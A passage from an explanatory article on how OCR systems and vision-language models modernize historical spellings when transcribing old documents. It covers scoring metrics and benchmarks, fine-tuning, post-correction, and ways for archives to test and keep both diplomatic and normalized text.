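| Situation (all numbers invented) | Image favours *antient* by | Result without the instruction | Result with the instruction |
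|---|---|---|---|
| Modern-looking context | 20 to 1 | *ancient*, 25 to 1 | *ancient*, 2.5 to 1 |
| Old spellings nearby | 20 to 1 | *antient*, 4 to 1 | *antient*, 40 to 1 |
| Old spellings nearby, blurred letter | 2 to 1 | *ancient*, 2.5 to 1 | *antient*, 4 to 1 |

The instruction changes the output only in the last row. In the first row, the letter is easier to read, but the model still corrects the only odd spelling in otherwise modern text. The same would apply to a pupil's single mistake in a well-spelled essay.

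A stronger instruction would preserve that word too, but it would cause errors in other cases. If the model became thirty times less inclined to expect *ancient*, it would narrowly choose *antient* in the first row. But if the page actually said *ancient* and a speck of dirt made the *c* look like a *t*, the image would be the same, and the model would wrongly write *antient*. An instruction can't separate the two cases unless it adds information about the document, such as its date or the writer's habits.

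Some OCR-specialized VLMs, such as LightOnOCR-2, can't receive instructions. A developer would have to train such a model further to change how it spells.

Asking a model not to guess works only if it can detect when it is guessing. Semnani and colleagues describe a model that couldn't read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter but did recognize that it was a letter. Its transcription included the sentence *Dit is een brief* ("This is a letter").

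## How preserved spelling is scored

Most tests of verbatim instructions couldn't show whether the instruction saved any spellings, because the researchers scored the results with overall error rates. On an ordinary page, those rates barely register a change of spelling. Take a page of 2,000 characters and 350 words, 12 of them in distinctive old spellings such as *imploy* and *antient*, each one letter away from the modern form. A model that modernizes ten of the 12 and copies everything else perfectly has made ten substitutions:

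CER = 10 / 2,000 = 0.5%

WER = 10 / 350 = 2.9%

Both figures would look excellent in a benchmark, even though only 2 of the 12 old spellings survive. A model that kept all 12 but misread one letter in each of ten ordinary words would have the same CER and WER. Beyene and Dancy (2026) note in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* that many systems report only these two rates.

The table compares these two outputs with a perfect copy. It gives each one a score against a diplomatic reference and another against a normalized reference in which an editor has modernized all 12 spellings.

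| Output | CER and WER, diplomatic reference | CER and WER, normalized reference | Old spellings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0% and 0% | 0.6% and 3.4% | 12 of 12 |
| Ten old spellings modernized | 0.5% and 2.9% | 0.1% and 0.6% | 2 of 12 |
| Ten ordinary words misread | 0.5% and 2.9% | 1.1% and 6.3% | 12 of 12 |

Anyone who chose by scores against the normalized reference would pick the only output that lost old spellings. An archive can easily make this mistake, because its existing transcriptions may come from published editions whose editors modernized the text.

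A diplomatic reference can also contain errors. Levchenko's two checkers agreed on 99.93% of characters, which still leaves one or two in dispute on a page of 2,000. These hardly affect the CER, but if one is in an old spelling, it changes the count of preserved spellings by one in twelve.

### One set of books under two rules

A benchmark can use more than one scoring rule. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* scores each model under both a diplomatic rule and a "reading" rule. It comes from FineBooks, a collaboration between the AI platform Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI that is testing whether open OCR models are good enough to reprocess old library books. The leaderboard uses 2,165 pages in English, German, French and Latin, taken from six natural-history volumes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in the Biodiversity Heritage Library (BHL). Experts transcribed the pages for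 IMPACT, an EU digitization programme, long before today's models existed.

FineBooks illustrates the two rules with a line from a Latin book of 1708:

| Rule | Reference |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic | clara intra Philoſophiæ Thalamos admiſsâ luce |
| Reading | clara intra philosophiæ thalamos admissâ luce |

The reading rule turns long *s* into round *s* and capitals into lower case. Suppose one model copies the line exactly, except that it writes both long *s* as round *s*. It has two errors in 45 characters under the diplomatic rule, a CER of 4.4%, and none under the reading rule. A second model keeps both long *s* but misreads *luce* as *lucc*, which gives it a CER of 2.2% under either rule. The second model therefore scores better than the first under the diplomatic rule but worse under the reading rule.

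The same reversal could happen over a whole book. Majstorovic and van Strien report in *FineBooks*, the benchmark's announcement, that an open model called dots.mocr reached 97.6% reading accuracy, with other leading models close behind. They still consider current models inadequate for scholarly transcription, because the models often modernize long *s* and ligatures. If a model changes all 40 long *s* on a 2,000-character page to round *s*, its CER is two percentage points higher under the diplomatic rule, so a model with a reading CER of 2.4% would have a diplomatic CER of 4.4%.

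Some recognizers' error rates should rise much less from the reading rule to the diplomatic rule. SquiddleOCR includes three small recognizers that Benjamin Kiessling trained for the OCR program kraken to keep long *s*, ligatures and historical spelling. The largest has 15.8 million parameters and a CER of 3.9% on kraken's test set. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for dots.mocr because the test documents differ. But a recognizer with a reading CER of 3.9% that kept every long *s* and capital would have a lower error rate than the model in the last example under the diplomatic rule and a higher one under the reading rule.

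Subtracting the reading CER from the diplomatic CER gives a rough measure of how much a model changes long *s* and capitals. It doesn't measure changes to the spelling of words, because the reading rule converts only letter forms. Writing *ancient* for *antient* counts as one error under both rules and cancels out in the subtraction, so a model could modernize such spellings and still have almost no gap between its two scores. The gap will also be small for later books, since printers largely gave up long *s* around 1800.

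Two other features of the leaderboard affect how to read its scores:

- FineBooks pools the edits from all pages before dividing by the total number of characters. If a model invents 2,000 characters on a nearly blank page, that costs as much as 2,000 misread letters elsewhere. FineBooks therefore also gives a separate CER for sparse pages.
- The confidence intervals reflect how much scores vary between volumes. With only six volumes they are wide, and FineBooks treats differences between models with overlapping intervals as noise.

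### What historians chose to count

The counting rule made a large difference in an early test of general-purpose models on old handwriting. In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to transcribe English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They report an accuracy of 84% to 93%, depending on how one evaluates capitals, punctuation and historical misspellings. At face value, these figures mean that more lenient counting lowers the error rate from 16% to 7% without any change in the transcriptions.

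Newer models have replaced all three, but the choice of scoring rule still matters. In Generative History's test of Gemini 3 Pro, about 70% of the word errors disappeared once the scoring excluded punctuation, capitals and other ambiguous features. The two tests didn't exclude quite the same things, so they don't show a trend.

Humphries and colleagues argue that strict attention to capitals and punctuation matters less when the aim is to search a large collection. That is a good reason to ignore capitals, and a historian searching for a subject may not mind modern spelling either. But if a score ignores changes to historical misspellings, a linguist can't use it to check whether the misspellings are still there. Separate scores for capitals, punctuation and spelling would show how much of the difference comes from spelling, which a range that combines all three does not.

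Levchenko scored models both with capitals counted and with capitals ignored, and the order of two models from 2025 changed. o4-mini had a lower character error rate than Claude-3.7 when capitals counted (6.87% against 7.32%), but a higher one when they were ignored (6.76% against 6.21%).

Human transcribers' scores also depend on the scoring rule. Humphries and colleagues found only one study of human error rates on historical documents, and it covered early modern Italian manuscripts in an uncommon script. The transcribers' word error rates were as high as 35% to 43%, depending on how the researchers evaluated errors.

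### Measures aimed at spelling

Levchenko introduced two measures for letters that mark a text's period. The *Historical Character Preservation Rate* (HCPR) is the share of such letters that a model keeps:

HCPR = period letters copied correctly / period letters in the reference

For her eighteenth-century Russian books, the period letters were *ѣ*, *ъ* and the two old forms of *i*. The *Archaic Insertion Rate* (AIR) covers the opposite error. It counts letters the model added that Peter the Great's reform had already removed, and its values can be given as an average per document:

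AIR = obsolete letters inserted / documents

A model can score well on either measure while transcribing badly. One that wrote *ѣ* for every *е* would keep every real *ѣ* and lose nothing on the HCPR for that letter, because HCPR is calculated only where the reference has a period letter. One that wrote purely modern Russian would have a perfect AIR of zero. The two measures are therefore best reported together, ideally with a third figure for how many of the period letters in the output are on the page. That figure would catch a misplaced *ѣ*, which AIR would miss because the letter was still in use at the time.

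HCPR also doesn't separate modernization from misreading. It counts a lost *ѣ* the same way whether the model wrote the modern *е* or something unrelated. The metric transfers poorly to English because an English book of 1730 has almost no obsolete characters apart from long *s* and a few ligatures. An old spelling like *imploy* uses only modern letters, so HCPR doesn't register whether the model preserved it.

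An insertion rate is also easy to misquote because its meaning depends on the denominator. Levchenko found archaic letters in 59% of GPT-4o's *files*, but Beyene and Dancy report this as 59% of its *errors*, which is a much stronger claim. A file with one archaic letter and fifty other errors counts as fully affected in the first figure, but only one of its 51 errors counts in the second.

For misspellings, the most direct measure is the share that a model restores to the standard form:

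restoration rate = misspelled words written in standard form / all misspelled words

The measure's denominator has to include the words the model copied correctly, which Lee and colleagues' percentages for FaithC4 leave out. The measure also requires a list of the misspellings and their standard forms. This list is simple to make when researchers introduce the misspellings themselves, but slow to make when the misspellings come from real documents.

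A count of restorations leaves out corrections to the wrong word. If a pupil wrote *definate* and the model wrote *defiant*, the misspelling is gone, but the output doesn't count as a restoration because it doesn't match *definite*. The count also doesn't measure damage to the words around the misspelling, and it can include misreadings of look-alike letters as corrections.

### Checking without a reference

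All of these measures require somebody to read the page first. *Lexicon checks* avoid that by comparing the output with dictionaries. Fink, Schulz and Springmann (2017), in *Profiling of OCR'ed Historical Texts Revisited*, improved a program that estimates which unfamiliar words are valid old spellings and which are recognition errors. Their example is *tnurm*, in OCR output from an old German text. The program can explain it as two changes to the modern word *Turm* ("tower"):

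*Turm* → *thurm* (old spelling, with *th* for *t*) → *tnurm* (recognition error, with *n* for *h*)

It handles each word as follows:

1. If the word is in a dictionary of modern forms, the program accepts it as correct.
2. If the word is in a list of known historical forms, the program accepts it as an old spelling.
3. Otherwise, the program looks for a dictionary word that a few spelling rules and recognition errors could have turned into this one. It scores each explanation by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, here P(*Turm*) × P(*t* → *th*) × P(*h* → *n*), and compares that with the scores of the other explanations.

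The program then uses its explanations for the whole text to re-estimate how common each word, spelling rule and recognition error is, and repeats the process. Fink and colleagues ran four rounds because more rounds didn't improve the results.

This separates *thurm* from *tnurm*, although a modern spellchecker would flag both. But it can't detect modernization, because the first step passes any word in the modern dictionary. If the book has *thurm* and a model writes *Turm*, the program accepts it. A page on which a VLM had modernized every word would look flawless. The program also skips words of three letters or fewer, so it wouldn't check *vnd* or *und*.

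A lexicon check can introduce modernizations if an editor accepts its suggestions. The original list of 145 spelling rules lacked some that early German printers followed, so the program treated certain genuine old spellings as errors and proposed the modern form. Fink and colleagues extended the list to 201 rules after noticing this.

The program might still reveal modernization indirectly, since it estimates how often each spelling rule applies in a text. An archive could run it on a VLM's transcription and on traditional OCR output for the same pages. If *th* for *t* appeared much less often in the VLM's version, the VLM probably modernized some of those words. Fink and colleagues didn't test this. They evaluated the program on two German books, from 1557 and 1609, transcribed by an OCR system in use at the time of their study.

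### A test for an archive's own pages

An archive can measure preserved spelling without transcribing whole pages, because it only has to check selected words. The following test should take a few days of one person's time, plus some help from a second reader:

1. Choose about 25 pages that represent the collection's writers or printers, dates and image quality. Avoid texts that are already online, since a model may have learned them in a modern edition.
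2. Before running any model, list about 12 clearly legible old spellings, misspellings or abbreviations per page, or about 300 in all. Write down the form on the page, its standard form and its position. Ask a second person to check the list against the images.
3. List the same number of ordinary words of similar length from the same pages. These show how often the model misreads words that it has no reason to correct. Where possible, include words that the writer spelled the modern way although an older spelling was still current, such as *ancient* in a book of 1730, because a model that over-historicizes may change them.
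4. Run the model with the prompt and settings the archive intends to use, and record the model's exact version. Do this on at least three days. When Levchenko ran 20 documents daily for a week, the standard deviation of word accuracy was 3.7% of the average for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 30.7% for Claude-3.5.
5. Sort each listed word in each run as kept, changed to the standard form, changed to something else, or missing. Count misspellings, old spellings and abbreviations separately, since a model may treat them differently.
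6. Compare the two lists. Suppose the model changed 24 of the 300 unusual forms to the standard form and got 12 others wrong, and misread 10 of the 300 ordinary words. The 12 other errors are about what misreading alone would produce. The 24 are a correction rate of 8%, and misreading is unlikely to account for most of them.
7. Allow for chance. With 24 changes in 300 words, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%. A model that corrects 1% of unusual forms would get through 300 of them without a single correction about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is greater still if most of the forms come from a few writers, because a model that alters a writer's favourite spelling once will probably alter it again.
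8. Transcribe three of the pages completely and compare them with the output, to catch invented text and changes to words on neither list.
9. Keep the lists and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the archive changes the prompt.

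## Training and workflows that keep the original spelling

If an archive's test shows that a model corrects too many words, the archive can change the prompt, train a model on faithful transcriptions, or change how it handles the text after a model has read the page.

### Training on an archive's own pages

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. When the examples pair page images with diplomatic transcriptions, the training penalizes the model for every letter it modernizes.

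Levchenko fine-tuned TrOCR, which reads one line at a time, on about 500 pages from her collection of eighteenth-century Russian books (495 pages and 13,456 lines, according to one of her two papers). The table compares the fine-tuned model's results with those of systems that were not trained on her pages.

| System | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| TrOCR, fine-tuned on the collection | 1.83% | 7.82% |
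| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.36% | 4.69% |
| Tesseract | 21.55% | 126.10% |
| PyLaia, trained on other Russian print of the period | 26.93% | 29.07% |
| Surya | 45.96% | 78.33% |

Levchenko didn't test all of these systems on the same pages, so the comparison between TrOCR and Gemini is only rough. TrOCR got fewer characters wrong but more words, which suggests that it made single-letter errors in many words while Gemini's errors were concentrated in fewer words. She also reports that 99.84% of TrOCR's lines matched the reference exactly, which can hardly be right if about one word in 13 was wrong.

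She calls the 1.83% an upper bound on what to expect, because the test lines came from the same collection as the training lines. PyLaia did much worse on new material: its developers report a CER of 2.40% on their own material, but on her pages the rate was more than ten times as high. Some of that increase may come from missed words or lines rather than misread letters. One misread letter usually makes the whole word wrong, so WER is normally several times CER, but PyLaia's two rates are nearly equal.

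Levchenko scored period letters for the general-purpose models but not for TrOCR, so the evidence that fine-tuning preserved old spelling is indirect. If a quarter of the words end in a hard sign and words average six characters, counting the space, hard signs make up about 4% of the text. A recognizer that regularly dropped them couldn't reach TrOCR's CER of 1.83%. TrOCR could still have lost most instances of a rarer letter such as *ї*.

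Transcription is most of the work in training a model, because somebody has to provide hundreds of carefully checked pages. A line recognizer also needs software to find the lines, so Levchenko fine-tuned a second model to detect regions of text. Training a model makes sense for a long run of similar books, but not for a box of letters in twenty people's handwriting.

An archive could save labour by having a large VLM write the training transcriptions. In *Bootstrapping AI*, Backer and Hyman (2025) tried this with typed letters by the American labour leader Samuel Gompers. They trained small models to correct Tesseract's output, using 10,000 letters transcribed either by volunteers or by a VLM. The median WER was 15.9% with the volunteers' transcriptions and 15.5% with Llama 3.2's, compared with 23.9% before correction. But office letters contain few old spellings. In a collection with many,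 the small model would learn any spellings the large model modernized as correct.

### CHURRO

Semnani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to make CHURRO, a transcription model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on pages from many collections, covering 46 language groups and including both print and handwriting, so an archive can use it without transcribing any pages first.

Their policy was that a system should only have to transcribe what is on the page, so they kept abbreviations and excluded heavily modernized collections. The result isn't strictly diplomatic, because they replaced ligatures with separate letters and rewrote fractions that were single characters.

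They also used VLMs to repair the transcriptions. Sixteen of the source collections had problems such as missing text or frequent errors, so Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested corrections, which the researchers reviewed. A VLM also restored spacing, line breaks and diacritics that editors had left out. These edits changed less than 5% of the characters, and the researchers checked samples by hand. But 5% is a lot for spelling, since modernizing all 12 old spellings on the earlier 2,000-character example page would change only 0.6% of its characters. Nothing suggests that the VLM did this often, but the 5% figure doesn't rule it out.

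Semnani and colleagues scored each page by similarity, which is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text. CHURRO averaged 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models they tested in 2025, averaged 80.9% and 63.6% and cost 15.5 times as much to run. Fine-tuning raised the small Qwen model's score on print by 14.5 points. CHURRO did badly on printed Chinese, which had only six pages in the training set, so its broad coverage doesn't guarantee good results on every kind of document.

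These scores don't separate old spellings from the rest of the text. The Qwen model that Vesalainen and colleagues fine-tuned on diplomatic transcriptions still changed *imploy* to *employ*, and CHURRO, which comes from a smaller model in the same family, may make similar changes. An archive should test CHURRO on a list of old spellings from its own collection before relying on it to preserve them.

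### Limiting what the model sees or writes

Giving a VLM one line at a time takes fewer resources than training it and stops modern spellings in one line from influencing the next, but it also removes nearby old spellings that might have helped. Levchenko compared single lines with full pages for 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Single lines lowered the CER for four of them, including Claude-3.7, from 7.32% to 5.63%, but raised it for Gemini-2.5-Pro, from 3.36% to 9.35%. Showing the model three lines and asking for the middle one was never the best of the three methods. Her figures for period letters cover only full pages, so it is unknown whether single lines preserve more of them. Single lines don't prevent modernization altogether, since Vesalainen and colleagues' Qwen model received them and still modernized spellings.

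A developer can also restrict a system's output to a word list, but a list of correctly spelled words stopped Gold and colleagues' recognizer from writing pupils' misspellings. A modern dictionary would likewise prevent a system from writing *antient*. A historical word list would allow both *antient* and *ancient*, so the choice would still depend on the model.

### Leaving out post-correction

Many projects add a step called *post-correction*, in which a language model fixes errors in a finished transcription. It usually works from the text alone. If the transcription has *imploy*, the language model can't check whether the printer set an *i* or the OCR system misread an *e*. It can only estimate which is more likely, and *employ* is the usual modern spelling. Skipping this step takes no extra work, but it leaves the OCR errors in place.

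Levchenko found that text-only correction consistently made transcriptions worse. When she also supplied the page image, the results were no better than when the correcting model transcribed the page without the earlier transcription. She thinks the models transcribed the page afresh instead of making small edits, because developers train chat models to write fluent text. She gives no error rates for either experiment, so it is unclear how much worse text-only correction made the transcriptions.

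In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026) extracted text from 14 modern Spanish works on the Visigoths and had Qwen3 8B correct it. The table shows their accuracy figures (100% minus the CER).

| Extraction method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 98.70% | 82.82% |
| Docling with Tesseract | 89.06% | 78.77% |
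| Docling with EasyOCR | 85.39% | 74.58% |
| PyMuPDF | 84.05% | 55.95% |
| Docling without OCR | 83.42% | 77.08% |

In one case the model changed the Latin word *possessores* ("owners") to the Spanish *poseedores*, though a historian quoting a Latin legal term would not want it translated. But it did not correct *vándulos*, an OCR error for *vándalos* ("Vandals").

Changes like these can't account for much of the loss. On clean scans, correction reduced Marker's accuracy from 99.56% to 51.66%, and respelling alone wouldn't make half the characters on a page wrong. Gómez Rey and colleagues mention that the model sometimes returned explanations instead of the corrected text, which would lower the score far more. They used only one small model and instructed it both to correct misspelled words and to keep the content exactly as it was. The study is a good reason to test post-correction before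 using it, but it doesn't measure how often a corrector normalizes spelling.

### The HIPE-OCRepair competition

*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of whether language models can repair old OCR text without correcting too much or inventing content. Such repairs would help libraries, which hold millions of pages that they processed years ago and can't afford to process again. Four teams corrected 740 passages from English, French and German newspapers and books without seeing the images.

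The organizers designed the scoring for search. Their reference transcriptions don't preserve long *s* or ligatures, and the scoring program ignores capitals and punctuation. The main measure is

error rate = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

where H is the number of characters that match and the other letters have the same meaning as in the CER. Because insertions also appear in the denominator, the rate can't exceed 100%. A *preference score* gives each passage +1 if correction improved it, −1 if correction made it worse and 0 if the score stayed the same, and then takes the average.

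| System | Error rate | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| BnF-Mistral, best run | 0.50% | 0.90 |
| BLOCR | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| L3i | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| No correction | 2.26% | 0 |

The fourth team, Zakaria-ENSIAS, isn't in the overall ranking because it skipped one test set. The team told Qwen3-8B to preserve historical spelling. Its preference score in French was 0.60, but its error rate was 1.85%, slightly higher than the uncorrected text's 1.76%. The system improved far more passages than it harmed, so severe failures in a minority of passages must have outweighed the improvements.

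Correction helped least where the text was already good. On German book pages with three levels of noise, the best error rates were:

- 0.29% for the cleanest text, from 0.40% before correction;
- 0.54% for moderately noisy text, from 2.40%;
- 0.82% for the noisiest text, from 5.46%.

BnF-Mistral, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, used the most elaborate method. The team first trained a 24-billion-parameter model on a large body of text, including about 80 billion tokens from the library's pre-1900 documents. This should make the model assign higher probability to old spellings. They then fine-tuned it on pairs of faulty and corrected text. Finally, they added an automatic check that sent suspicious corrections back for another try, and the share of flagged output fell from 42% to 6%. The competition doesn't show how much each step contributed, so it would be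 premature to credit the historical training text.

Ehrmann and colleagues say the gains show that the text is easier to search, not that its historical form has been faithfully restored. Even the winning system had an error rate of 0.50%, and the example page that lost 10 of its 12 old spellings had an error rate no higher than that.

### When correction is worth having

There is a strong case for post-correction when the OCR is poor and the reader mainly wants to search the text. A search for *boulangers* ("bakers") fails if the OCR text has *boulamgers*, and few people searching a newspaper archive would want that for the sake of fidelity.

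Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, ran five OCR systems on 94 short passages from historical newspapers held by a library in Lausanne, then had ten language models correct each system's output. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the character error rate (CER) by 44.5% on average, while Qwen3 32B increased it by 2.4%. GPT-4o, an older model, improved the three noisiest transcriptions but made the two cleanest slightly worse, raising the CER of one from 2.90% to 3.03%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved all five, so stronger models can evidently correct cleaner text without making it worse overall.

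Their own example of a successful correction includes a small silent change. The newspaper printed *A cette heure* ("at that hour") without an accent on the capital, and Tesseract copied it correctly. Gemini 3 Pro then changed it to *À cette heure*, as a careful French typist would write today. A student of French printing might notice the change, though someone searching the archive would not.

The raw text of the Gompers letters was worse, and correction helped more. GPT-4o reduced the mean WER from 35.6% to 20.3% without the images. But when Backer and Hyman had GPT-4o transcribe the images directly, the WER was 12.0%. An archive that still has its scans and can afford to process them should consider transcribing them again before trying to correct the old text.

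Greif, Griesshaber and Greif (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition*, gave the correcting model both the image and an existing transcription from Transkribus, a platform for historical documents. This brought the CER below 1% on 30 pages from German city directories of 1754 to 1870. In early trials, giving a model its own previous transcription made no noteworthy difference, so the benefit may come from using a different system's transcription. Levchenko saw no such benefit on her Russian books, perhaps because the models ignored the text she gave them.

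Much of this disagreement makes sense if correction repairs some words and damages others. Let *e* be the share of words that the OCR system got wrong and *f* the share of those that the corrector fixes. Let *h* be the share of words in old spelling and *m* the share of those that it modernizes. Ignoring other kinds of damage, correction lowers the number of wrong words only if

*e* × *f* > *h* × *m*

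Suppose, using invented rates, that 3.4% of the words in a text have old spellings, and that a corrector fixes 60% of the OCR errors but modernizes half of the old spellings. The corrector therefore breaks 1.7 words in every hundred. If the OCR system got 10% of the words wrong, the corrector repairs six in every hundred, a clear gain. If the system got only 1% wrong, the corrector repairs 0.6 and leaves the text worse than before. The break-even point is an OCR error rate of about 2.8%. This calculation weights every word equally, but a linguist would lose half of the old spellings whatever the error rate.

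### Normalizing as a separate task

Archives can keep the old spelling and still make texts easy to search by making a diplomatic transcription first and then producing a normalized version from it, with links between the two. In Camps and colleagues' work on medieval abbreviations, copying the abbreviations first and expanding them afterwards worked about as well as expanding them directly, which is some evidence that working in two steps needn't reduce accuracy.

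Domingo and Casacuberta treat spelling normalization as translation from old Spanish or Slovene into the modern language. Their system learns from pairs of sentences in old and modern spelling. Given an old sentence *x*, it looks for the modern sentence *y* with the highest probability P(*y* | *x*). A VLM that silently modernizes spelling makes a similar calculation, but the user of a normalization system has asked for the change and still has the original sentence.

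The oldest of their four methods, character-based statistical translation, works as follows:

1. It splits the words in each pair of sentences into characters and lines up the old and new spellings.
2. It records which short strings replace which, and how often. From *dexa* and *deja* it learns that *x* can become *j*.
3. It learns which sequences of characters are common in modern spelling. This matters because modern Spanish keeps the *x* in words such as *examen*.
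4. For a new sentence, it combines both kinds of evidence and outputs the version with the best score.

The other methods were a neural translation system trained from scratch and two small pretrained language models, mT5 and mBART. The table shows the CER of each output against the modern reference.

| Method | Cervantes's plays | *Don Quixote* | Eighteenth-century Slovene |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 8.1% | 7.9% | 21.7% |
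| Statistical translation | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Neural translation | 1.4% | 1.9% | 26.2% |
| mT5 | 4.8% | 1.7% | 48.9% |
| mBART | 5.8% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

Statistical translation was the only method that worked well on all three collections, though the differences on *Don Quixote* were not statistically reliable. The Slovene collection had only 3,600 sentence pairs for training, compared with 48,000 for *Don Quixote*, and two of the methods left the Slovene text further from modern spelling than it started. On the plays, mT5 and mBART also did worse than no normalization when measured by words, although the paper reports an improvement. Newer language models might well do better, but an archive with few training examples has good reason to try statistical translation first.

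### One record with both layers

A record for one line of the sonnet from *Don Quixote* could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Sonnet, line 4, with a link to that part of the page image |
| Diplomatic text | No me dexa mi amo ni vn bocado. |
| Normalized text | No me deja mi amo ni un bocado. |
| Changed words | Word 3: *dexa* → *deja*; word 7: *vn* → *un* |
| Standard applied | Present-day Spanish spelling; wording and punctuation unchanged |
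| Origin of diplomatic text | Name and version of the recognizer; name of the person who checked it against the image |
| Origin of normalized text | Name and version of the normalizer; not checked by hand |

A reader who searches for *deja* finds the line and sees the original spelling, *dexa*. A linguist can search the diplomatic text alone, or list every word in which *x* became *j*. The TEI tags for original and regularized spelling can store the same pairs of words.

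Linking the words also makes some mistakes easy to catch. In one sentence from *Don Quixote*, both mT5 and mBART normalized the spelling correctly but left out the end of the sentence. A program could flag the omission because several words in the diplomatic text would have no counterpart in the normalized one. It would have to allow for legitimate changes in the number of words, such as the old spelling *shalbe* for *shall be*. A wrong replacement, such as *Salí* for *Salid*, would appear in the list of changed words, where an editor could reject it without consulting the page.

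The links don't help if the model that read the page has already modernized the spelling. If a VLM transcribes *dexa* as *deja*, both layers contain *deja* and the record shows no change. Only comparing the diplomatic text with the image can catch this error. The diplomatic text therefore needs more careful checking than the normalized text, which the archive can regenerate whenever a better normalizer appears.
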